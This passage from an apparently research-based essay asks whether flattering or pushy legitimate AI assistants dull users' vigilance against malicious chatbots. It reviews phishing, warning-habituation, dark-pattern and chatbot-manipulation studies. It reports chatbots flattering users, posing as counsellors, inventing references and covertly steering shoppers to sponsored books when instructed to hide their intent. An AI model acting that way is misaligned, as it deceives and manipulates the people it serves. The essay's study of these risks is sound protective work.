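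Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, observed this in an experiment. They asked 115 university students and staff to process an inbox, without mentioning that it contained four phishing emails. One imitated a Google Docs sharing notice, and 70% of participants typed their password into the fake page it linked to. Among participants whose eye movements the researchers could track, those who were fooled read this email for an average of 2.5 seconds before clicking. Another email, which asked for credit card details, fooled 30%. The most common reason people gave for distrusting it was that it asked for sensitive information, and several said they trusted no email about money.

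The emails differed in other ways too, so the gap between 70% and 30% can't be attributed to a single feature, but it fits the likelihood-ratio explanation. Routine notices often ask people to open documents and sign in to accounts. Emails asking for card details are probably rarer, and participants still treated those requests as a warning.

To be useful, a warning sign also has to mean much the same thing to different people. Zheng and Becker observed 27 university staff processing emails and found that they mostly looked at the same details but drew different conclusions from them. For example, they disagreed about whether a work email sent from a free email account was suspicious. Two thirds of them remembered having had security training.

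### Legitimate emails that look like phishing

Urgency may already have been a fairly weak warning sign of phishing in email more than a decade ago. In *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues* (Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues, 2015), five experts rated 25 phishing and 25 genuine emails for urgency on a five-point scale. The phishing emails averaged 2.98 and the genuine ones 2.44, but the difference missed the strict significance threshold that the researchers had set because they were comparing 13 features. With only 50 emails, this doesn't show that urgency was uninformative, but features such as impersonal wording and suspicious links separated the two kinds much more clearly.

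The researchers also re-examined how 59 students, who had not been told that the study was about phishing, had handled these emails in a role-play. The students handled only 42% of the urgent emails correctly, compared with 55% of the rest. A correct response meant keeping a genuine email or deleting a phishing one, so the errors include both false alarms and missed phishing. The urgent emails also differed from the others in ways besides urgency. Parsons and colleagues still anticipated part of the cover argument by advising companies that want customers to trust their emails not to stress urgency.

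A newer dataset, *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026), makes it possible to separate the two kinds of error. The researchers used ChatGPT to write emails for a fictional energy company, in pairs with similar subjects and tone, and gave some of the legitimate emails suspicious features. Urgent language appeared in 62.3% of the phishing emails and 10.4% of the legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6. Links and attachments had ratios barely above 1. Because the researchers chose how often each feature appeared, these ratios don't describe real inboxes. They do show that a plausible-looking warning sign can be weak evidence. If one email in 100 were fraudulent, a ratio of 6 would mean that an urgent email had only about a 6% chance of being fraudulent.

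Thirty people took a short course on phishing and then judged all the emails. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones (a d-prime of about 1.9). Each additional suspicious feature made people more likely to catch a phishing email, but it also cut the odds that they would judge a legitimate email correctly by about 32%. People were better at recognising legitimate emails than phishing on 16 of the 17 email topics. The exception was surveys and prize promotions, where genuine messages perhaps sound most like scams, although that category contained only seven emails.

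The immediate result of the resemblance was therefore more false alarms, as with Hunt's FedEx message. Techdirt's *Phishing Makes People Wary Of Legit Emails* describes an extreme case from a study by a company that sold anti-phishing software, in which people recognised 82% of phishing emails but only just over half of the genuine ones from places such as banks. *Assessing end-user awareness of social engineering and phishing*, an experiment that CybSafe summarises, found that participants correctly identified only 36% of legitimate emails and 45% of illegitimate ones. Many who spotted a fraudulent email couldn't give a convincing reason.

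Whether overlap leads to false alarms or to missed scams depends on how much evidence people need before they suspect a scam. Someone who has just finished a phishing course will probably suspect a pushy email from the bank, but someone who has investigated 50 such emails and found them all genuine has good reason to stop checking. Legitimate products provide cover for malicious ones only if people become less suspicious in this way, and these studies didn't follow anyone long enough to see whether they do.

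Researchers could test the cover claim directly by sending one group legitimate messages that are rarely urgent and another group legitimate messages that often are. After some weeks, they would send both groups the same urgent scams. If the second group failed to recognize more of the scams, that would strongly support the claim, at least for email. None of the phishing studies discussed here included such a test.

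### When malicious messages are rare

In most laboratory studies of phishing, about half of the emails are attacks, a much larger share than most people get in their own inboxes. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) varied the share in a simulated office job where each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed when attacks made up 1% of the emails. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that blocks most attacks leaves people worse at catching the rest.

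If legitimate AI products multiply faster than malicious ones, they could also make a warning sign less useful, even if they were perfectly well behaved. Stricter norms against urgency or flattery would do little to prevent this, because it would result from the number of legitimate products rather than their behavior.

It isn't clear whether the rarity of threats makes people worse at recognizing them or only less ready to report them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for targets such as weapons in simulated baggage or abnormalities in medical images. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but were no worse on average at distinguishing targets from other things. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases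 in the evidence people needed, so the average increase may be an overestimate. But in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) found that rarity could also make people worse at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones, although detection was close to chance throughout their experiments.

People seem to learn how rare a threat is more from experience than from being told. Canfield and colleagues told some participants what share of the emails was phishing, which made no apparent difference to their performance. Caruso and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each judgement whether they had been right.

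Outside the laboratory, users who check an urgent message and find it genuine learn at once that the check was needless, but those who give personal details to a malicious chatbot may never learn that it was malicious. This uneven feedback would probably make people more trusting, though it might not affect everyone that way. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people who received no feedback widened a category when examples of it became rare. Users who seldom learn the truth might similarly start to call mildly pushy messages scams.

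### Urgency also acts on the reader

The calculation so far counts urgency only as evidence, but urgency can also stop people from weighing evidence at all. Embrey and Kaivanto (2022) argue in *Many phish in the C* that no single rule describes how people respond to phishing. In their model, a person may deliberate, click out of routine or click on impulse, and the message's wording and circumstances affect which happens. Scammers invent reasons for immediate action because strong emotions fade quickly and a delay would give the target time to think.

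A user who acts on impulse never checks for the warning sign, so that user is no worse off when legitimate products make it less reliable. But legitimate messages can also make clicking routine, which attackers can exploit with well-made imitations. Embrey and Kaivanto point out that employees open links and attachments from colleagues without much thought, because checking them all would bring most organisations to "a slow crawl".

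Studies disagree about whether urgency and attractive offers help people recognise phishing. Singh and colleagues found that they did. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), a large study of employees in different industries, found that emails about a limited offer led to considerably more dangerous clicks than other kinds. It also found that the Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect, did not significantly predict what employees did. The results may differ because participants in the earlier experiments were asked to sort phishing from other emails, while employees getting on with their work may simply want the offer. If so, making legitimate products less pushy would restore a useful warning sign mainly for people who stop and think.

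### From a single email to a conversation

Phishing usually imitates a particular sender, so the recipient can check whether the message really came from that sender. In the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, participants who looked at the sender's details fell for fewer of the phishing emails. A malicious chatbot doesn't need to imitate an existing product. It can operate under its own name, with its own app and website, so checking the sender reveals very little. An article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, draws a similar contrast between phishing, which exploits people's automatic trust in senders they already know, and romance scams, in which the scammer has to build a persona from scratch.

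The starting odds that a contact is malicious may also be very different. For an assistant downloaded from a well-known company, the chance is well below 1 in 100, while for an attentive stranger on a dating site it may be higher. A user who assumed the stranger was as safe as the assistant would misjudge the stranger even if every warning sign had kept its value.

Cover should be less of a problem in a longer conversation, which can produce more evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each independent sign multiplies the odds that a contact is malicious. To extend the invented example, suppose an urgent contact later demands a fee before the user can withdraw their own money, and that this is 50 times as common among malicious contacts as among legitimate ones. The two signs together make the contact 94% likely to be malicious if few legitimate contacts are urgent, and about 50% likely if many are.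 Even 50% is ample reason to stop, so weakening one sign does little harm if a stronger one appears in time. But this calculation works only if the signs are independent, and the same scripts may well produce both the urgency and the fee demand.

The malicious system also has some control over when the evidence arrives. If it behaves exactly like a companion app for three weeks, each pleasant day has a likelihood ratio of 1. Those weeks are evidence against a hurried scammer but not against a patient one, so a user worried about patient scammers has as much reason for caution on the last day as on the first.

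## What repeated exposure does to vigilance

A person who talks to an AI assistant every day may receive thousands of flattering or pushy messages a year, nearly all of them from lawful products. They might stop noticing flattery and pressure, and so miss them when they come from a fraudster. Or they might get better at spotting them, as frequent travellers learn to recognise airport touts. If repeated exposure mostly has the second effect, pushy legitimate products leave the public better protected against malicious ones instead of providing cover for them.

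Psychologists have evidence of both effects. Most of it comes from security warnings, shopping websites and news headlines, and hardly any from chatbots.

### How people tune out repeated warnings

Habituation is one of the simplest kinds of learning, and researchers have found it even in single-celled organisms. In a common account, described in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain forms a model of something it encounters, automatically compares each later encounter with that model, and responds less when the two match. The paper's appendix contrasts this with the learning of Pavlov's dogs, which came to associate a signal with food. Habituation does not require a signal to be followed by a consequence such as food. A user can become habituated to a warning without deciding that it is pointless or doubting that the danger is real.

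On this account, attention should recover after a break, because the model fades. It should also recover if the warning's appearance changes, because the new version no longer matches the model.

For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling with later ones. It fell much less for "polymorphic" warnings, which changed their appearance. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023), which reviews this research, reports that habituation was significantly greater for security warnings than for images of ordinary software.

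To see how attention to warnings changes over days, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Participants saw each of 40 different warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied, for example by turning red or jiggling. Both brain activity and eye movements showed attention declining within each session and over the week. Participants' eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Varying the warnings slowed the decline but didn't strengthen the overnight recovery.

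Less brain activity needn't mean worse decisions, since familiar things take less effort to read. The team therefore ran a field test with 102 students, who spent three weeks reviewing apps from what they believed was an independent app store. Each weekday they had to install and rank three out of ten apps, and the store listed the permissions each app requested before it was installed. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and used a short quiz to check that they knew the rule.

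At first the students rejected 87% of these risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected only 55%, while those who saw varying styles rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so even a few a day were enough to produce the decline.

The students had other reasons to relax. Those who installed a risky app found that nothing bad happened, which is some evidence that the store was safe, and refusing an app meant finding another one to review. But both groups had the same harmless apps and the same extra work after a refusal, so these reasons can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. The gap is good evidence that inattention was also a cause. At the end of the study, participants still rated the risky permissions as very worrying, at 6 out of 7 on average, even though they had been reacting to them less.

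It is hard to say how quickly the same thing would happen with a chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening rarely takes the breaks that let attention recover. But a chatbot seldom flatters a user twice in the same words. That variety might keep users attentive, as a changing warning does, or they might get used to the flattery whatever the wording.

### When harmless notifications dull people to a real warning

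The students ignored the same kind of warning that they had grown used to. The cover claim also requires that people who grow used to one company's behaviour then overlook the same behaviour in an unfamiliar malicious system. Researchers call this carry-over generalisation. Studies of phishing warnings found early signs of it. Korka and colleagues cite one in which people who recognised a warning from a trusted website were less likely to read a similar warning on another site. But those people had already seen a security warning, so the study couldn't show whether harmless messages have the same effect.

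Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *The Fog of Warnings*. They recruited 600 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. Participants had ten seconds for each picture and believed that every mistake would cost them five cents of their bonus. After each picture, a notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. The researchers designed this notification to look like Firefox's request for permission to use someone's location.

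Each participant also saw one unexpected message, apparently triggered by an outside website. Half saw it after the first picture, before any score notification, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already clicked through 14. Some participants got a location request, which closely resembled the notifications, and others got a request to install a browser add-on, which resembled them somewhat less. Two other groups saw Firefox messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet that contained macros (small programs that attackers sometimes use to spread malicious software). The remaining participants saw a picture of a yellow duck.

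After people had clicked through 14 notifications, acceptance of the location request rose from about 25% to about 46% (2.6 times the odds), and acceptance of the add-on rose from about 25% to 39% (1.95 times the odds). Acceptance of the two messages that looked different did not rise. People also responded faster to the lookalikes. The estimated response time for the location request was about 4.2 seconds when it came first and 3.1 seconds when it came fifteenth. The duck was included to test for tiredness, since tired people should have dismissed anything more quickly, but participants took about as long over it in either position.

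The result for the location request is fairly solid, but the add-on result is weaker. Its p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for a rise and so makes significance easier to reach. On a two-tailed test, it would have missed the usual threshold.

The evidence that carry-over depends on a close resemblance is also weaker than Vance and colleagues suggest. Only about 3% of people accepted the message about saving a program, whether they saw it early or late. That is so few that the data are compatible with anything from a sevenfold fall in the odds of acceptance to a sevenfold rise. People also responded faster to that message when it came late (p = 0.021), although Vance and colleagues treat this as no difference. Carry-over may therefore extend beyond close lookalikes. Alternatively, participants may simply have learned where to click, which Vance and colleagues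 acknowledge they could not fully rule out.

The experiment also showed its notifications within about five minutes, while participants worked under time pressure. The same five researchers later published a follow-up, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. They again found that habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. Making the warnings look different or requiring a different kind of response reduced the effect. They also argue that carry-over can occur even in people who can consciously tell the two kinds of message apart. If so, a user could pass a test on spotting scams and still miss one while busy.

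Browser makers can use this finding because they want people to notice their warnings. A fraudster who profits from being mistaken for an ordinary assistant wants to go unnoticed, and so will copy whatever the ordinary assistant looks like.

### Losing alarm without losing the urge to comply

This research is difficult to apply to persuasion because ignoring a security warning is dangerous, whereas ignoring a scammer's urgent message is safe. Someone who has grown used to countdown timers may no longer find them suspicious, but they probably don't hurry because of them either. Habituation helps a malicious system only if people lose their alarm at a tactic faster than they lose their tendency to give in to it.

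Whether that happens may depend on what people usually do when they meet the tactic. Participants in the Batman experiment had learned to click "continue", and then accepted more of the requests that looked similar. Web users may have learned a similar habit from cookie banners. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that people click "accept" out of habit because so many banners have given them no real choice. Vance and colleagues quote Böhme and Köpsell's earlier observation that automatic responses seem to spread from moderately important notices, such as software licences, to decisions about safety and privacy.

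People who click by habit may also fail to notice when the message changes. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, participants saw the same dialogue box many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

An assistant that manages a user's calendar and shopping could easily create this kind of habit. It asks whether to book the appointment, reorder the tablets or share an address with the courier, and the user nearly always says yes because the requests are sensible. A malicious assistant that asked for something harmful in the same form would be more likely to get a yes because of those earlier approvals. Korka and colleagues mention a study of a bot that helped people settle privacy decisions affecting several of them. After repeated use, participants said they had become habituated to its prompts and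 that familiarity made them more confident dealing with it.

A companion app that begs its users not to leave instead gives many of them practice at refusing, because they want to go and eventually do. Flattery is different because it often asks for nothing. A user who has grown used to praise may find it less suspicious but also less pleasant, and these studies don't show whether the suspicion or the pleasure fades faster.

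### Failing to notice dark patterns on websites

Frequent exposure to dark patterns in apps does not seem to make most people good at spotting them. For *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (2020), Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues spent ten minutes using each of 240 popular Android apps and found dark patterns in 95% of them, averaging more than seven per app. They then tested 589 people online on five of these patterns. Most didn't recognise them, and *Theorizing Deception* (2024), a review of theory in this field, puts the figure at 55%. Di Geronimo and colleagues call this "DP-blindness", by analogy with people's tendency to overlook on-screen advertisements. They found that it affected experts too, and partly for that reason had two researchers classify the app recordings together.

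In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), Bongard-Blanchy, Doublet and colleagues surveyed 406 people and found them generally aware that manipulative designs can influence what they do online. But someone can know this and still not notice that a particular box is already ticked.

DP-blindness is not necessarily habituation, because failing to notice a tactic once doesn't show that someone used to notice it. They may never have known, for example, that a pre-ticked box was a sales tactic. Evidence of habituation would have to come from people who noticed the tactic at first and noticed it less over time. Di Geronimo and colleagues found that people recognised more dark patterns after learning about them. This suggests that some hadn't known what to look for, although the explanation may also have made them pay more attention.

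In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) measured how such designs affect people's choices. They told a representative sample of Americans that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and varied how hard it was to decline. In the mild version, people could click "accept (recommended)" or look for a way to decline under "other options". In the aggressive version, those who tried to decline had to read about identity theft and wait ten seconds. According to Di Geronimo and colleagues, 11% accepted the plan when there were no dark patterns, 26% with the mild ones and 42% with the aggressive ones.

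The mild version more than doubled sales, generally without making people angry at the company as the aggressive version did. Most customers didn't sense that anything had gone wrong. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that companies run similar tests in private and keep the designs that make the most money. If so, companies will tend to settle on pressure that falls just short of annoying people, which is the kind least likely to teach them anything.

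*A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) found that experiments consistently show dark patterns significantly change behaviour, although the size of the effect varies a great deal. Outside interventions to protect people have mostly failed. The review also found few reliable links between personal characteristics and susceptibility. This fits poorly with Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding that less educated people were more vulnerable to mild dark patterns, and it does not support the idea that a large group of experienced users has learned to resist.

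These dark-pattern experiments show how people respond to a tactic at one moment, after years of exposure that nobody measured. None of them followed the same people through repeated encounters over days or weeks, as the app-store experiment did for security warnings. A three-week experiment has examined sycophantic chatbots, but no known study has tested whether using a legitimate assistant for weeks makes people worse at recognising a malicious one.

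*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) suggests how researchers could measure this. It concerns tools that advise people on decisions, and divides the effect of a tool at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the tool's influence on people with no previous exposure, and the habituation effect is whatever previous exposure adds. To test whether legitimate assistants provide cover for malicious ones, researchers could randomly assign people to use a legitimate assistant for months or to use none, then introduce the same malicious chatbot to both groups. Any difference in the chatbot's influence on the two groups would come from the months of use.

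"Habituation" has a wider meaning in that paper than in the warning experiments because it includes learning. Experienced users might follow a tool's advice more often whether it is right or wrong, or they might become more selective, following it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A study that measured only how often people followed the advice could confuse the two.

### How exposure could teach people to spot a tactic

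Marketing scholars have long argued that people learn from being sold to. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which people gradually form beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. People learn this from their own experience, from talking to others and from commentary in the media. Once they come to see a behaviour as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. For example, a customer who comes to see a shop assistant's compliment as a sales technique responds to it differently from then on.

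Under the model, exposure to flattering assistants should make users more vigilant, but only if they recognise the flattery as an attempt to influence them. A customer can easily guess why a shop assistant on commission praises a coat. The reason a chatbot praises an essay is less obvious, and a user may attribute the praise to a friendly personality. In that case, years of flattery would teach the user little about persuasion.

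*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people do learn. The study compared people with AI agents that operate a web browser. The researchers used code to insert dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites, then asked 29 people to complete 10 to 20 shopping tasks each without telling them what the study was about. The participants avoided the dark patterns about two thirds of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the type of pattern.

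| Dark pattern | How it works | Avoided by participants |
|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | Makes one option much more prominent | 100% |
| Forced action | Demands an unrelated step, such as creating an account | 92% |
| Fake social proof | Displays invented reviews or popularity | 91% |
| Pop-up ad | Interrupts the task with an offer | 86% |
| Confirm shaming | Makes the user feel guilty for declining | 85% |
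| Disguised ad | Makes an advertisement look like part of the page | 60% |
| Trick wording | Uses confusing phrases such as double negatives | 47% |
| Preselection | Ticks a box in advance | 44% |
| Hidden information | Conceals costs or options | 18% |

In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had improved with experience. One had become used to the "moral pressure" of messages that shame people for declining, and could now reject them. Another had grown more cautious about pre-ticked boxes. Guo and colleagues suggest that participants always avoided false hierarchy because it is so common that they have learned to deal with it.

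That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Guo and colleagues chose all nine patterns because they are common, yet participants fell for pre-ticked boxes more often than not. Familiarity seems to have helped mainly with tactics that people can see. The study didn't measure participants' past exposure, and their memories of having improved are weak evidence that they did. They were also young, well educated and frequent online shoppers, so they had more practice than most people.

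Another result from the same interviews supports the cover claim. Before explaining the study's purpose, the researchers asked participants about the pop-ups, protection plans and offers they had seen. Of the 29 participants, 25 believed these came from the websites themselves. "I feel like that's pretty normal in my experience," one said. An outside party had added manipulative features to trusted websites, and most participants took them for ordinary business because real websites behave similarly.

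None of the web research discussed here comes closer than this to showing cover at work. But Guo and colleagues had no comparison group of people used to better-behaved websites. People might have trusted the additions simply because they appeared on familiar companies' pages. A malicious chatbot running under its own name wouldn't have that advantage.

### Why covert manipulation teaches so little

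People learn to judge things well when they find out whether they were right. The more visible dark patterns provide some of this feedback. Someone who clicks on a disguised advertisement lands on the wrong page within a second, and someone who overlooks a pre-ticked insurance policy may eventually see it on a card statement. Hidden information often provides no feedback, because a shopper who never sees the cheaper option doesn't know they missed it. Participants in SusBench avoided hidden information least often, which is consistent with this explanation. But people also find it harder to avoid something they can't see, so the result doesn't prove that poor feedback was the cause.

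Flattery from a chatbot gives users even less to learn from. Suppose an assistant calls a weak business plan brilliant and the business fails a year later. The owner can blame the rent or a competitor, and may remember the assistant as their only supporter. Emotional pressure is a little easier to learn from. A user who stays to hear "one more thing" may feel annoyed a minute later, as some participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

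Psychological inoculation is meant to teach people what experience leaves out, by giving them a weakened example of manipulation with a warning and an explanation of how the trick works. Researchers have tested it mostly with online games and short videos about misinformation. Simchon and colleagues (2025) combined 33 such experiments, with 37,075 participants, and found that inoculation made people better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news without making them more inclined to reject news in general.

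Everyday use of a flattering assistant exposes people to flattery without the warning or explanation that inoculation includes, so we shouldn't expect it to protect them in the same way. The news experiments also don't show that inoculation would protect people in conversation. Participants knew they were supposed to judge the headlines or posts, whereas a person chatting with an assistant is usually trying to get something else done. Most interventions in Schaffner and colleagues' review failed, which is a reason for caution because those experiments measured what people did when a design was actively working against them.

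### Better judgement and general distrust

In signal detection theory terms, exposure could make people better at telling scams from legitimate messages, or it could only make them more likely to call any message a scam.

Suppose users recognise 60% of malicious contacts and wrongly suspect 10% of legitimate ones, and repeated exposure raises the share of malicious contacts they recognise to 80%. If exposure improved their judgement, they might still suspect only 10% of legitimate contacts. If it merely made them warier, they might suspect 25%. Where one contact in 100 is malicious, the warier users would catch 20 more malicious contacts in every 10,000 contacts than before, but raise 1,485 more false alarms, or about 74 for each extra catch.

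Researchers have argued over which of these changes inoculation produces. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of two well-known inoculation games and concluded that players had become readier to call any news false but no better at distinguishing true from false. The later, larger meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues weakens their conclusion for inoculation as a whole, but the dispute shows how easily researchers can mistake general suspicion for skill at spotting false news, even in experiments designed to teach that skill.

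Unguided experience seems even more likely to produce plain suspicion. One SusBench participant described an instinct to close anything that pops up on the screen, "even if it's good for me". This habit protects against pop-up ads, but it would also lead someone to close a real security warning or a prescription reminder. Similarly, a user who has learned to discount an assistant's urgency may ignore a correct warning that a symptom needs attention today.

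Some of this harm falls on the companies themselves. In *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping*, Voigt, Schlögl and Groth (2021) asked 204 people to buy a hooded top from an invented online shop. About two thirds used a version with five dark patterns, including repeated pop-ups and an item added to the basket without asking, and the rest used a clean version. On a five-point scale, annoyance averaged 3.4 in the manipulative shop and 2.3 in the clean one. Trust in the shop's good intentions averaged 3.1 in the manipulative shop and 3.4 in the clean one. The difference in trust may partly reflect the questionnaire, which introduced people to dark patterns before asking whether they trusted the brand.

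The experiment involved only one shop, so it can't show whether people would also have trusted the next shop less. That question matters more than the first shop's loss in judging whether benign persuasive products provide cover for malicious ones. If users blame only the product that pressured them, they will be no warier of a malicious one they haven't used before. If they start to distrust assistants in general, they will be harder to deceive, but honest companies will lose customers because of what their competitors did.

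### What decides whether exposure dulls or teaches

Exposure seems to teach people most when a tactic is easy to see and quickly has an unpleasant result, and to dull their vigilance most readily when the tactic is mild and people usually say yes. Legitimate assistants could make their users harder to fool in some ways and easier to fool in others. An app that starts an argument and then asks for money to continue it may well teach people to be careful about paying chatbots. An app that asks kindly about someone's health and then gives useful advice teaches them that kind questions are safe. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the malicious chatbot that people trusted most asked its questions that way.

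Publicity could shift the balance towards learning, because people can learn to recognise a tactic without first suffering a loss. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o and explained why, it gave users a name for behaviour that many had perhaps enjoyed without thinking about it. Making risky requests look different from routine ones might also help. If an assistant's requests to spend money looked different from its requests to move a meeting, users would be less likely to approve both out of habit. That would protect users of honest assistants from their own mistakes, but a malicious assistant could present its risky requests as routine ones.

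Criminals can also choose their tactics. If years of commercial pressure have made people wary of countdown timers but comfortable with sympathetic questions, a competent fraudster will use the questions. Exposure could therefore make people more vigilant on average across the tactics that legitimate products use, but more vulnerable to the ones that malicious systems adopt.

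## Why manipulation in a chat passes for ordinary help, and whether noticing it protects

Experiments on websites and security warnings are only indirect evidence of how people react to a chatbot. Since 2024, researchers have also studied people reading or holding conversations in which an AI flatters them, steers them or promotes a product. The cover claim assumes that people in such conversations can recognise manipulation when legitimate products haven't made it look normal, and that recognising it helps them resist. These studies give the first assumption some support, but the second looks much more doubtful.

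### The tactics people catch and the ones they miss

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users and showed each 11 short scenarios, most modelled on real incidents. Each scenario had a user's request and two possible replies, only one of which contained a manipulative tactic. The researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, but didn't reveal that one reply in every pair was.

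Almost everyone recognised the flagrant cases of manipulation. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised it when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. Just as many did when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending products to buy, and 29 did when one posed as a licensed counsellor. But only 19 noticed the padding in a long answer to a coding question, and only 17 noticed the excessive flattery in a chatbot's very generous guess at the user's IQ.

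People therefore noticed conduct that would be scandalous in a human or that obviously served a seller. They were much more likely to miss behaviour, such as flattery, that lawful assistants display every day. This is roughly what we would expect if benign products provide cover for malicious ones, since flattery is one of the behaviours the two most clearly share. But people are often slow to notice flattery from other people too, so chatbots may not be the reason they miss it.

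The interviews probably overstate how much people would notice on their own. Participants could compare a manipulative reply with an honest answer to the same question, which makes the manipulation easier to notice, but people in an ordinary chat see only one reply. One participant said they would "feel warm-hearted" at an assistant's praise for someone who had stopped taking medication. After reading the more careful reply, they asked, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?"

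All the participants were between 18 and 29, and each tactic appeared in only one scenario. The near-perfect score for sexual and emotional intimacy comes from a case involving a child. Many more people might have missed the tactic in a gentler companion app.

Some of the paper's totals are also inconsistent. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the tactic in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but they also report that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics (68%). They count 17 people as recognising flattery in one place and 25 in another. The higher counts may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the tactic. By either count, people recognised flattery less often than most of the other tactics.

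### How manipulation comes to seem normal

Participants who missed a tactic often took it for normal chatbot behaviour. They read compliments as politeness and padding as thoroughness. Some were focused on the task and paid little attention to anything but the answer. Others doubted their own judgement or trusted the AI too readily. One, who rated their understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said they would have believed they were in the top 1–2% for intelligence.

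Another common reaction was "that's probably just how the LLM works". Shi and colleagues asked participants who was responsible for each manipulative reply. When a chatbot invented academic references, 13 people blamed the model itself, 11 blamed the company and two blamed the user. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company and eight blamed the model.

Blaming a chatbot's odd behaviour on a technical fault is often reasonable, because lawful chatbots do misbehave by accident. ChatGPT, for example, became too flattering after an OpenAI update. But a user who assumes a fault has no reason to wonder who is running the system. A human con artist who asks strange questions can't count on the same excuse.

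Normalisation can also affect people who notice a tactic. In the 310 cases where participants recognised the tactic, they still preferred the manipulative reply 57 times (18%). They did so in eight of 25 cases for flattery and one of 31 for product recommendations. One participant described a chatbot's flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Another, discussing advertising in AI answers, said that "everyone expects this to be part of the business model".

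These people could identify the behaviour and saw little wrong with it, which is what normalisation would look like. But they were a minority, and their choice wasn't necessarily foolish, since someone who knows a compliment is inflated may enjoy it without believing it. The danger is that people who accept flattery from assistants in general may no longer treat it as a reason to look more closely at an unfamiliar one.

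The interviews can't show that legitimate products caused this tolerance. Shi and colleagues recruited only people who had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month, so the study had no newcomers for comparison. Participants may have learned to accept polite exaggeration from friends and shop assistants before they ever used a chatbot.

In some interviews, however, lawful products' bad behaviour had made people more alert instead of providing cover for malicious products. One participant recognised the invented references because ChatGPT had often given her links that didn't match its claims. Another was suspicious of the product recommendations because an assistant had previously answered a request for advice with what seemed like random Amazon links. A third quickly noticed an intrusive personal question because a chatbot had once unexpectedly asked about their boss.

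All three remembered something conspicuous, and flattery is rarely conspicuous. They were also describing events from memory, and Shi and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well people thought they understood AI and how many tactics they recognised. Previous encounters probably help with some tactics, but these interviews don't show that experienced users are generally harder to manipulate.

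### Steering that shoppers rarely notice

People trying to get something done notice much less manipulation than people an interviewer has asked to look for it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer had randomly picked one in five of the books they saw to be "sponsored", but most of the readers didn't know this. Some used a search page that put the sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models of early 2026, with instructions that differed between groups.

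| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

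If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The results didn't differ significantly between the five models.

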